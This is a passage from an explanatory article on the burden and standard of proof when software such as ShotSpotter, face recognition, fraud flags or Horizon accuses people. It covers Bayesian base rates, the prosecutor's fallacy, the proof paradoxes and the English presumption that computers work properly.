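# Burden of proof when an AI system is the accuser

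## What changes when software makes the accusation, and who must prove what?

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed claim. In most legal systems it falls on the accuser, who for most of legal history was a person relying on other people, such as victims, witnesses or inspectors. Police forces, courts and welfare agencies now also rely on accusing software, meaning programs whose output amounts to a claim that a particular person did something wrong or is likely to. Examples include breath-alcohol machines, DNA-matching programs, face recognition, fraud detection systems, risk scores and language models that write reports about people. An output that singles out one person is called a flag. The law of proof developed around human accusers, who can take an oath and answer questions. Courts and agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, continental Europe and Australia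 have since had to decide what a flag proves, who must back it up, and what the accused may see to contest it.

A Chicago murder case involves most of these questions. On May 31, 2020, during the unrest after the police murder of George Floyd, Michael Williams, then 65, gave a ride to a neighbour, 25-year-old Safarian Herring. A bullet killed Herring in the passenger seat. Williams told police that it came through an open window from outside, but detectives decided that he had fired it. WTTW News reported in *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* that they relied on ShotSpotter, a network of microphones whose software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and estimates where they came from. Williams spent 11 months in jail. His later lawsuit, which CBS News covered, alleges that police and prosecutors never established a motive or found a weapon or a witness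 to the shooting. In July 2021 prosecutors conceded that they lacked enough evidence, and a judge dismissed the case. ShotSpotter's contract with the police had warned officials not to rely on the system, in most cases, to detect shots inside vehicles.

SoundThinking (2026), the company behind ShotSpotter, denies that its product accused anybody. It stresses that ShotSpotter identifies gunfire, not individuals, that police arrested Williams nearly three months after the alert, and that the arrest report never mentioned the system. It also takes credit for his release, because it told prosecutors that the acoustic evidence did not support a shot inside the car. Even on that account, when prosecutors read the alert as a shot from inside the car, they were in effect accusing Williams, because the only other person in it was the man who died. In 2026 Williams accepted Chicago's offer of a $500,000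 judgment, which included no finding that the city was responsible.

### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. One is the burden of production, the duty to offer enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. New York Courts, in *What is burden of proof?*, describe the test as whether the evidence gives a rational basis for a decision. A prosecutor who charges drunk driving but offers no evidence that the defendant drove will lose before the jury deliberates.

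The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses if the matter stays in doubt. *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a Maryland boy's schooling, shows the effect of the burden unusually clearly. His parents challenged the special-education plan that the school district had written for him. The administrative judge thought the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court placed the burden on the district, the administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief.

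The justices added that very few cases are so evenly balanced. Such cases may be more common when the main evidence is a software output that neither the accused nor the court can examine, because then nobody has much to add for or against the accusation.

A standard of proof sets how convinced the decision-maker must be. Four of them recur in cases about accusing software:

- Probable cause is the level of justified suspicion that US police need for an arrest or a warrant. An officer has it when a shopkeeper points out the man who has just robbed her and he is still holding the till.
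- "More likely than not", which US lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, governs most civil suits. A builder who sues over an unpaid bill wins if the judge thinks it slightly likelier than not that the customer owes the money.
- Clear and convincing evidence lies between the ordinary civil standard and the criminal one. Some US jurisdictions demand it of a plaintiff who alleges fraud, since a wrong finding would stain the defendant's reputation.
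- Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction. Jurors who think that the defendant probably stole the car must acquit.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that standards of proof divide the risk of error between the two sides. The parties share that risk about equally in a private money dispute, while society takes almost all of it in a criminal trial.

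Let *p* be the probability that the accused did it, *A* the harm of finding against an innocent person, and *B* the harm of clearing a guilty one. Finding against the accused has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and clearing them has an expected harm of *p* × *B*, so finding against them does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the civil standard. If a wrongful conviction is ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Courts give juries words rather than numbers, though, and the justices in *Addington* admitted that they knew of no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand those words. A program's confidence score can't simply be used as *p* either, because *p* also depends on the base rate, the share of people in the group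 being checked who did the thing in question.

A rebuttable presumption treats a fact as true until the other side brings evidence against it. For example, someone who proves that she posted a correctly addressed letter usually benefits from a presumption that it arrived. In US federal civil cases, the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* requires the opponent to produce evidence to rebut the presumption, but leaves the burden of persuasion on the party who had it originally. If the addressee testifies that no letter came, the sender has to prove delivery after all. Rebuttal is harder when the presumed fact is that a machine worked properly, because the accused has no evidence as simple as her own memory to offer.

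### The formal burden and the practical one

When software makes the accusation, the formal accuser is still a prosecutor, an officer or an agency, and people handled Williams's case at every step. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described his allegations in *Williams v. City of Chicago* (2023). He alleged that one lieutenant approved probable cause on the evening of the arrest and another approved the murder charge two days later. He also alleged that a detective testified to a judge that the shot came from inside the car, and that another testified about what the ShotSpotter evidence meant to a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to indict. The court let his unlawful-seizure claims go forward, but it had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and no trial ever tested them. Whether or not they were true, the state bore the burden of proof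 throughout.

The formal burden of proof is the one a legal rule assigns. The practical burden is the work someone must do to avoid losing. Software can shift the practical burden onto the accused while the formal rule stays the same. This commonly happens when a court or official presumes that the output is correct, when somebody withholds the means of testing it, or when the penalty falls before any hearing.

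Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Stephen Mason, who co-edits a practitioner text on electronic evidence, argues that the people the Post Office prosecuted based on its accounting software had no means of producing such evidence. The prosecution still has to persuade the court of guilt, but a defendant who cannot meet the burden of production leaves the software's output unchallenged, and that can be enough to persuade the court. An officer who assumes that the system is right creates the same difficulty at the police station, even without a legal presumption.

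Withholding the means of testing has much the same effect. The parents in *Schaffer* argued that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to make that a general rule because the parents could see every record the school held on their son and had a right to an independent expert evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's. An accused person who faces a proprietary program may have no access to its source code (the human-readable text used to build the software), no validation study (a test on cases whose true answer is known) and no expert. The Court's reasons for leaving the burden on the weaker side then apply much less strongly. However, *Schaffer* interpreted one education statute, and the justices noted that outside criminal law, who bears the burden is not normally a constitutional question. Legislatures are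 mostly free to move it in either direction.

Williams's lawyers faced a version of this problem. *How AI-powered Tech Landed Man In Jail With Scant Evidence* (Associated Press, 2021) described the algorithm behind the prosecution's theory as secret. The defence asked for a hearing on whether the ShotSpotter evidence was scientifically acceptable, and outside groups backed the request in the MacArthur Justice Center's *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021). SoundThinking replies that defence counsel had the same recordings as the prosecutors and failed to raise the point about enclosed cars. This reply seems weaker than the company intends, because recordings are of limited use to someone who does not know what the system cannot do, and the defence never had to disprove the state's theory.

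The third route, a penalty before any hearing, can make the standard of proof irrelevant. Williams spent 11 months in jail, and no jury weighed the evidence against him. The Baltimore Banner reported that in October 2025 police pointed guns at Taki Allen outside a Maryland high school and handcuffed him after an AI gun detector raised a false alarm. He had a crisp packet in his pocket. The burden of proof did not apply, because nobody had charged him with anything.

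Benefit agencies can also reverse the formal burden of proof. By default, the burden lies on the party seeking a change, which is the agency while payments continue. Once the agency has stopped payments because of a flag, the claimant becomes the party seeking a change. Whether the burden then shifts depends on the statute, but stopping payments first gives the agency an argument that it would not otherwise have.

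### The stages at which an output can count

The same output can meet several standards in the course of one case, and different people apply them.

Police often don't have to meet any standard of proof to investigate, and they may follow up a lead from almost any source. To stop someone briefly, US officers need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts they can state. Daniel Ortiz, a co-plaintiff of Williams, alleged that a ShotSpotter alert was the only reason officers stopped and handcuffed him outside a laundromat, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed that claim to proceed too. Chicago's watchdog agency had by then found evidence of a gun-related crime in only about 9 per cent of the alerts confirmed as probable gunshots, according to CBS News. The other 91 per cent were not necessarily false, since people can fire a gun and leave no trace, but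 the figure is still relevant to how much suspicion an alert can justify by itself.

Arrest requires probable cause, which courts judge by everything the officer knew at the time. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that an uncorroborated conclusion by AI is not enough to establish it (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). A judge or a grand jury may review the arrest or the charge afterwards, but only for probable cause, and a grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side. No single standard governs benefit cut-offs, the administrative counterpart of arrest. Agencies commonly act on their own finding first, and if the claimant gets a hearing, the usual test is "more likely than not".

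The next stage is admission as evidence, where the judge decides whether the jury may hear the program's output. The party offering the output, called the proponent, has the burden of proof. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the proponent of expert testimony to show that it is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied, so a program's result can be admitted in a murder trial on what is in effect the civil standard. Some states, including Illinois, use the older *Frye* test, which depends on whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts the method.

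To convict, a criminal jury must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court must find that a claim is more likely true than not. These standards apply to the case as a whole, so US jurors can convict without being sure beyond reasonable doubt that the software was right, if the other evidence convinces them. When the software's output is nearly the only evidence, however, they effectively have to be sure of the output to be sure of guilt. Most US convictions come from guilty pleas, without a jury ever applying the criminal standard.

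The standard of proof usually drops again when a sentence or penalty is decided. US judges generally decide disputed sentencing facts on the "more likely than not" standard, but a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. Agencies that impose civil fines also mostly use "more likely than not".

### Four types of accusing software

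What an output can prove also depends on what kind of claim it is. Some outputs are measurements. A breath-alcohol machine reports a quantity, and the accusation comes from a statute that sets a limit. Technicians can check the machine against a sample of known concentration. ShotSpotter is closest to this type, since it estimates the place and time of a sound.

Other software, such as a DNA program or a face recognition system, measures how well two samples match. The result is evidence about whether they came from the same person, but not about whether that person committed a crime, since someone can leave DNA on a door handle during an innocent visit. Researchers can test such a program on pairs of samples whose true source they know.

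Fraud detection systems infer wrongdoing from records. For example, a program may find that a claimant's declared income differs from a tax file and treat the gap as a sign of fraud. This inference takes more steps than a measurement, and each can fail. The file may be wrong, the two agencies may count income over different periods, or the claimant may have made an honest mistake. The inference is also harder to test, because someone has to investigate a sample of cases, including people the program did not flag, to find out who committed fraud.

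A risk score predicts what a person may do, so neither side has a past event to prove. This difficulty arose in *Addington*, long before such scores were common in courtrooms. The Texas courts had doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person would be dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the criminal standard suits "specific, knowable facts" and required clear and convincing evidence for committing someone to a mental hospital. It reasoned that a stricter rule might block treatment for people who needed it, and that doctors and relatives would have continuing chances to correct a mistake. One could instead conclude that no one should lose their liberty over a claim too uncertain to prove. How far the Court's reasoning applies to a risk score depends largely on whether anyone goes back to check for mistakes.

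The table gives the usual US position for each type.

| Type | Example | Stage at which it mainly counts | Standard at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Breath alcohol | Arrest, then verdict | Probable cause, then beyond reasonable doubt |
| Compares | Face match | Investigation, then arrest | None for a lead, then probable cause |
| Compares | DNA match | Admission, then verdict | More likely than not, then beyond reasonable doubt |
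| Infers from records | Benefit-fraud flag | Benefit cut-off or civil penalty | Usually more likely than not, if there is a hearing |
| Predicts | Risk score | Sentence | More likely than not for disputed facts; no settled standard for the score itself |

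## How likely is it that a person flagged by software did it?

A court cannot tell from a program's accuracy alone whether a flag meets any of these standards. If a vendor truthfully reports that its fraud detection system flags only 5 per cent of honest people, the chance that a flagged person is a fraudster could be 3 per cent or 82 per cent, depending on how common fraud is among the people checked. An official cannot conclude from the vendor's figure that the chance is 95 per cent.

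### From a flag to a probability

Let G mean that a person is guilty, I that the person is innocent, and F that the program flagged them. P(F | G) is the probability of a flag given guilt, and P(G | F) is the probability of guilt given a flag. There are two ways to calculate the chance that somebody is both guilty and flagged: P(G) × P(F | G) and P(F) × P(G | F). The two must be equal, which gives Bayes' theorem:

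P(G | F) = P(F | G) × P(G) / P(F)

The same reasoning gives P(I | F) = P(F | I) × P(I) / P(F). Dividing the formula for guilt by the formula for innocence cancels P(F) and leaves the odds form of the theorem:

P(G | F) / P(I | F) = [P(F | G) / P(F | I)] × [P(G) / P(I)]

The posterior odds, which are the odds of guilt after taking the flag into account, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds of guilt before anyone considers the flag. If investigators know nothing else about the person, these odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the flag is if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. The probability of guilt is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4.

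Suppose a benefits agency runs a program on 100,000 claimants, 2 per cent of whom are committing fraud. The program flags 90 per cent of the fraudsters and 5 per cent of the honest claimants, which is 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudsters and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest people. Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged claimants, or about 27 per cent, are committing fraud. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by the likelihood ratio of 18 (0.90 / 0.05) gives the same result, expressed as posterior odds of 18 to 49.

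This flag is useful evidence because it raises the probability of fraud from 2 per cent to 27 per cent, and may well justify a closer look. But an agency that treated it as proof would be wrong nearly three times out of four. For a flag to be more likely right than wrong, the program must flag fewer than 1,800 honest people, a false positive rate below about 1.8 per cent. For 95 per cent of flags to be right, it can flag only about 95 honest people, a rate of about 0.1 per cent. Catching more fraudsters would hardly help. If the program caught all 2,000 and still flagged 5 per cent of honest claimants, only 29 per cent of its flags would be right.

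The same program also gives much stronger or weaker evidence when the agency runs it on a different group of 100,000 people:

| Base rate of fraud | True flags | False flags | Share of flagged people who committed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 180 | 4,990 | 3% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |

Agencies seldom know the base rate exactly, because their records omit the fraud they have missed, but a court can still ask how high the prior probability would need to be to meet the standard of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates this with *State v. Boyd* (1983), a Minnesota paternity case in which the expert evidence implied that one unrelated man in 1,121 would match the child's father genetically. Any prior probability above about 0.8 per cent made the defendant at least 90 per cent likely to be the father, so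 the exact figure hardly mattered. It matters a great deal for the fraud program, where the likelihood ratio is 18. Guilt becomes more likely than not only if the prior exceeds about 5 per cent, and it reaches 95 per cent only if the prior exceeds about 51 per cent, which means the court must already have thought the person more likely guilty than innocent.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The official who turned a 5 per cent false positive rate into 95 per cent certainty committed the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to mistake the probability that an innocent person would be flagged for the probability that a flagged person is innocent.

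The fallacy is a serious error even when the evidence is very strong. DNA programs report a likelihood ratio, which compares how well a sample fits the suspect with how well it fits a stranger. Suppose the ratio is one million and, before the DNA test, five million other people were each as likely as the suspect to have left the sample. The prior odds on the suspect are 1 to 5 million, so the posterior odds are 1 to 5, a probability of roughly 17 per cent. Put another way, if one person in a million matches by chance, about five of the others will match too, and the suspect is one of about six. A prosecutor who told the jury that the odds against innocence were a million to one would be badly wrong.

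The match raised the probability that the suspect left the sample from one in five million to one in six. Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake and call it worthless because five other people would share it. If independent corroboration, such as a record of who had keys to the building, cuts the possible sources to 1,000 people, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of about 99.9 per cent. This is still only the probability that the suspect left the sample, which he may have done innocently.

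Sally Clark's case shows how the fallacy can affect a real trial. Her two baby sons died suddenly, in 1996 and 1998, and an English jury convicted her of murdering them. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that a child in a family like hers had a 1 in 8,543 chance of sudden infant death, and that the chance of two such deaths was therefore 1 in 73 million. Treating that figure as the probability that she was innocent ignores how rarely a mother murders two of her children, and a jury has to compare the two explanations. On rough assumptions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the chance of a double murder at 1 in 100 million, which would make natural deaths the more likely explanation. An appeal court eventually overturned the conviction. Meadow was also wrong to multiply the chances, because genes or a home environment that put one child at risk may put a brother at risk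 too.

### Searching a large database

The more innocent people a program searches, the more likely it is to wrongly match at least one of them. Let *q* be the chance that it wrongly matches a given innocent person, and *n* the number of innocent people it searches. If its errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a million, this chance is 0.1 per cent for a database of 1,000 innocent people, 63 per cent for a million and almost 100 per cent for ten million.

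Experts disagree about how much the size of the database searched should count against a match. In the 2008 case of John Puckett, investigators had compared DNA from the victim of a 1972 rape with 338,000 profiles, and only Puckett's matched. An expert testified that his profile should occur in about one in 1.1 million Caucasian men. Following a 1996 recommendation by the US National Research Council, the defence's DNA expert, Bicka Barlow, multiplied that frequency by the size of the database and estimated the chance of a coincidental match at roughly one in three.

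Peter Donnelly and Richard Friedman, among others, object that Barlow's figure approximates the chance that the search would turn up somebody if the culprit were not in the database, whereas the jury had to decide whether Puckett was the source. The search also eliminated everyone else in the database, which makes the match slightly stronger evidence against him than it would have been without a search. If a database contained everyone in the world and produced one match, that match would be nearly conclusive, yet the multiplication would make it look worthless.

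Donnelly and Friedman seem to be right about the likelihood ratio, but a jury needs the posterior odds that the suspect did it. When police first identify a suspect through a database search, there is often little other evidence against him, so his prior odds may be one in several million. If detectives already had good reason to suspect him, the posterior odds after the same match are much higher.

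Their argument also relies on the search ruling people out. A DNA search can come back empty, but a face search typically returns the closest faces it can find, whether or not the culprit is in the gallery of photographs. A bigger gallery is more likely to contain the culprit, but if it does not, the closest wrong face will usually be a better lookalike. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues measured this in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) by removing the right person from galleries of police booking photographs. The average similarity score between the photograph used for the search and the closest remaining face rose from 0.18 with 500 images to 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with 24,000, on a scale where identical images score 1.

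### When the second piece of evidence depends on the first

Investigators can combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. If a hair colour match has a ratio of 40 and a DNA match a ratio of 200, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 become posterior odds of 8 to 1. This works only if one match makes the other no more or less likely, both among guilty people and among innocent people.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed a robbery conviction that rested on careless multiplication. Witnesses had described a couple whose features included his beard and moustache, her blond ponytail and their yellow convertible. The prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume a probability for each feature, and multiplying them gave 1 in 12 million. Nobody had measured those probabilities, and the features were not independent. If every bearded man also had a moustache,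 for example, the correct product would be 1 in 3 million. The prosecution also invited the jury to treat the figure as the probability of innocence.

Probability theory can handle dependent evidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) points out that the theory does not require a court to assess evidence one item at a time, so a court can evaluate dependent items together.

 For a face match followed by a line-up, the joint ratio is:

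ratio for the face match × P(witness picks the suspect | guilty, matched) / P(witness picks the suspect | innocent, matched)

Investigators go wrong on the last term. An innocent person matched by the software is more likely than a random innocent person to look like the culprit, and a witness may pick him for that reason. *Too good to be true* (2016), a paper on suspiciously unanimous evidence, lists a chance resemblance to the culprit among the things that can bias an identity parade, and a face search selects for resemblance instead of leaving it to chance.

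Argueta and colleagues measured this effect in 104 people at the University of Notre Dame. Participants learned a face by sorting photographs, took a one-minute break, then viewed a line-up of six photographs one at a time. When the right person was present, they picked him 54.9 per cent of the time. In other line-ups, the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike that face recognition software had found in a gallery of images. Participants picked this innocent man 8.2 per cent of the time when the gallery held 500 images, 8.7 per cent when it held 5,000 and 20.2 per cent when it held 24,000.

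The likelihood ratio of a pick therefore falls from about 6.7 with the smallest gallery to 2.7 with the largest. If the odds of guilt were even after the face match and before the pick, a detective who used 6.7 would think the suspect 87 per cent likely to be guilty, when the right figure for the largest gallery is 73 per cent. These figures are uncertain, because the largest gallery supplied only six lookalikes, and one or two striking ones could have moved the result. Police galleries can be far larger, though. In one wrongful-arrest case, Michigan searched 49 million photographs.

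### Can a high probability be enough?

If a vendor improved its fraud program until 95 per cent of the people it flagged were guilty, should a court find against one of them on the flag alone? Lawyers and philosophers have debated questions like this, known as the proof paradoxes, since the 1970s.

In the gatecrasher puzzle, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid, and nobody can tell which ones. The organisers sue one spectator. It is more likely than not, at 50.1 per cent, that this person did not pay, but most people feel that the organisers should lose. If they could win, they could also win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. In the blue bus puzzle, an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian in a town where one company owns 80 per cent of the buses. Most people feel that this share is not enough to make the company pay. In a criminal version, 99 of 100 prisoners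 kill a guard, and there is no evidence of which prisoner did not take part.

The blue bus hypothetical has its origin in a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about 1 a.m. on February 6, 1941, a bus forced a driver in Winthrop, Massachusetts, into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus leaving the far end of the route at 12:45. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that this was not enough to go to a jury, since the bus could have been a private or chartered one. Favourable "mathematical chances" did not suffice, and the tribunal needed an "actual belief" in the claim. Under that test, a judge who has only a software score, and can say only that the odds favour guilt, should find for the accused. However, the odds in *Smith* only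 "perhaps" and "somewhat" favoured the driver, and the court did not discuss how it would treat a probability of 99.9 per cent.

Some theorists think that the intuition behind the puzzles is just a bias. They argue that eyewitnesses are often wrong and that courts that refuse good statistics will make more mistakes. Philosophers rarely take this side, and Lewis Ross writes that defending liability in the blue bus case is "heretical" in recent philosophical discussion. English judges have had a related argument about family cases. After the Court of Appeal criticised probabilistic reasoning in *Re A* (2018), Hunt and Mostyn (2019) replied that following the laws of probability keeps fact-finders from contradicting themselves, though they did not claim that good fact-finding requires Bayesian calculation. If probability is all that matters, a verdict may rest on a score alone, provided the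 posterior probability of guilt meets the standard. A court would need a trustworthy base rate and false positive rate to know whether it does.

The score has to cover everything the accuser must prove. Fraud usually requires both a false statement and dishonesty. If each is 70 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49 per cent. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* argues that this is not a problem, because the law requires only that each point meet the standard separately. That may fit legal practice, but it would let an agency win even when it was more likely than not wrong on at least one point.

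#### Individualised evidence

All evidence relies on groups to some extent, which weakens the common reply that a court needs evidence about this defendant and the share of gatecrashers in a crowd is evidence about a group. An eyewitness who is right 70 per cent of the time is persuasive because of how such witnesses perform in general. A sharper test, from the philosopher Martin Smith, is whether a mistake would call for an explanation. If a witness reports a blue bus and the bus was red, something went wrong that needs explaining, whereas there is nothing to explain if a company owns 70 per cent of the buses but not this one.

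Under Smith's test, a breath-alcohol reading could support a verdict on its own, because a high reading from a sober driver would mean that something had malfunctioned or contaminated the sample, but a fraud flag based on a claimant's age and neighbourhood could not, however high its success rate. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (2023) uses this test to argue that software evidence may sometimes count as individualised when a database search has produced a DNA match. Some US appeal courts already accept such matches without corroboration. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), a judge wrote that a one-in-a-quintillion chance of another source could support a guilty verdict if the DNA's location, quantity and type were inconsistent with casual contact. However, that figure covers only the chance of a coincidental match. If a laboratory mislabels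 one sample in 10,000 in a way that produces a false match, the likelihood ratio cannot be much above 10,000, however rare the profile.

#### Sensitivity

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains the intuition with a property called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. (In statistics, the word instead means the share of guilty people that a test catches.) Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket does not know from the odds alone that it lost, because she would believe the same if it had won. If she reads the winning number in a newspaper, she does know, even if a possible misprint makes her just as likely to be wrong. The crowd figures in the gatecrasher case are like the lottery odds, because they would be the same if this spectator had paid.

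For software, the question is whether the program would still have flagged this person if they had been honest. A flag based on undeclared wages would probably disappear, but one based on a postcode would not. Even a sensitive flag has to be weighed with the base rate. In the example with 100,000 claimants, the program clears 95 per cent of honest people, so a flag based on undeclared wages could be sensitive for most fraudsters, yet a flagged person would be only 27 per cent likely to be guilty.

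Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, argues that the account implausibly makes every wrongful conviction somebody's fault. The reason seems to be that a court that convicts an innocent person holds a false belief, and a false belief is never sensitive. If courts may convict only on sensitive evidence, every wrongful conviction then breaks the rule. Michael Pardo argues that courts should care about safety, roughly whether the belief could easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

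The most damaging objection comes from Enoch and colleagues themselves. They ask which legal system you would choose for your children: one that convicts only on sensitive evidence, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They call preferring the first "knowledge fetishism". Sensitivity explains why people distrust bare statistics, but in their view it cannot justify courts making more mistakes.

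#### Incentives

Enoch and colleagues justify the distrust of statistical evidence on practical grounds. In the stadium example, John is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts rely on crowd statistics and 98 per cent of the crowd are gatecrashers, he will lose in court whether or not he pays, so he may as well not pay. Evidence that depends on what he does, such as a video of him climbing the fence, gives him a reason to buy the ticket. Likewise, a claimant whom a program will flag because of her postcode gains no protection from filling in her forms honestly. This view counts against verdicts that rest on scores built from characteristics people cannot change. But Enoch and colleagues accept that a court has no practical reason to refuse accurate statistics that do not weaken incentives. They think DNA is usually acceptable, partly because offenders can rarely predict whether a sample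 will match them.

How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. Few claimants know how a tribunal weighs evidence, and many would be honest anyway. The argument also rules out too much, as its proponents partly concede, because evidence of motive seems to weaken incentives in the same way and courts accept it. An honest claimant would probably complain that the agency punished her for something she did not do, and the argument leaves this out.

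#### Missing evidence

David Kaye and Dale Nance offer a reply that needs no special theory of statistical evidence. If the accuser brings only a statistic when a conscientious investigation would have produced more, the court should treat the gap as a reason to doubt the claim, or refuse to find against the accused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not solve the gatecrasher or prisoner puzzles, where nobody could have found more evidence. That is less of a problem when software is the accuser, because investigators can usually look further. A benefits agency can ask the claimant about the discrepancy or check her wages with her employer. If it does neither, a tribunal has good reason to reject a case based on the score alone.

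## Does the accused have to show that the computer was wrong?

The calculations so far assume that the program did what its designers intended. Criminal courts in England and Wales also presume this unless there is evidence to the contrary, so someone has to raise a doubt about the computer first. Before anyone managed to do that, courts had relied on figures from a faulty accounting system to convict hundreds of people who ran post offices.

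### Section 69 and its repeal

The burden used to fall on the party relying on the computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred statements in computer-produced documents from evidence unless that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think the statement inaccurate because the computer had been used improperly. The party also had to show that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

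Little evidence could be enough to prove that a computer was working. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld a shoplifting conviction based on till records. A store detective who was not a computer specialist had testified that the tills and the central computer were working. The judges thought that prosecutors would rarely need an expert to prove this.

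In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from data entered wrongly, which section 69 did little to catch. It also pointed out that people often rely on documents from somebody else's computer and cannot vouch for how it was running. The courts already presumed that mechanical instruments such as traffic lights were working properly, and the Commission thought this would be enough for computers too. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption took its place in 2000.

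The presumption relieves the proponent only of the burden of producing evidence that the computer worked. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the burden returns to the proponent if someone can show that the software "may not have been functioning correctly". That threshold sounds low, since an accused person does not have to prove that the computer was wrong, or even that it probably was.

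### Why the presumption is hard to rebut

A broken traffic light usually fails visibly and keeps failing, but software can process millions of transactions correctly and mishandle one because of a rare combination of events. The person at the keyboard then sees a wrong total, which looks the same whether the cause is a bug, a typing mistake or theft. The operator or its supplier holds the error logs, engineers' notes and other users' complaints needed to identify the cause.

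English prosecutors must disclose material that might undermine their case, but they have to look for it and recognise it first. If the defence asks for fault records, the prosecutor can reply that it has not identified a fault. The accused then needs the records to show why she should have the records. (Access to source code and raw data raises further problems, which the next section covers.)

Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas, four specialists in software and system reliability, argued in 2020 that the presumption also rests on a mistaken idea of how software fails. Almost every large program contains errors, so a program that is running normally can still produce a wrong output when conditions trigger one of them. On this view, a court should ask whether a fault could have produced the disputed output, because asking whether "the computer was working" is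 of little use.

A system can also be right almost all the time while its accusations are often wrong. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their books every month and the software reports a false shortfall in one balance in 10,000. It is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but it still reports 12 false shortfalls a year. If 12 branch managers steal in the same year, half of the reported shortfalls are false. The Law Commission would be right here that computers usually work, but that would be a bad reason to convict anyone.

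### Horizon

The Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who are mostly self-employed, ran the branches under contract. At the end of each accounting period they counted their cash and stock and entered the figures, and Horizon compared these with the amounts its transaction records implied. It reported any difference as a shortfall or a surplus.

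Bugs could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. After a problem at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015, engineers investigated a bug that affected cash deliveries. A screen stayed open when it should have closed, and each extra press of the Enter key recorded the same delivery again. Horizon recorded an £8,000 delivery four times, so it expected £32,000 and showed a false shortfall of £24,000.

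The standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded payment of whatever shortfall Horizon showed. The system gave them no way to record a dispute, and they had to accept the figure before they could start the next accounting period. Some paid out of savings. Others, afraid of losing their branch, declared cash they did not have. That was false accounting, and the Post Office, which investigated and prosecuted its own cases, charged them with it.

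Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000 at the village branch Jo Hamilton ran in Hampshire. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its investigator had reported finding no evidence of it. It dropped that charge when she admitted false accounting and agreed to repay the money. It refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer, so no court had to consider whether Horizon worked.

#### Seema Misra's trial

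Seema Misra did contest the Post Office's Horizon software. The Post Office accused her of stealing nearly £75,000 from the branch she ran at West Byfleet in Surrey. She admitted false accounting, denied theft and stood trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for records of Horizon's faults, and the judge refused to stop the case when they did not receive them all. He reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money. Investigators had found nothing incriminating at her home, and the prosecution offered no evidence about her bank accounts. He left the jury to decide whether Horizon was, as the prosecution maintained, a tried and tested system. They convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

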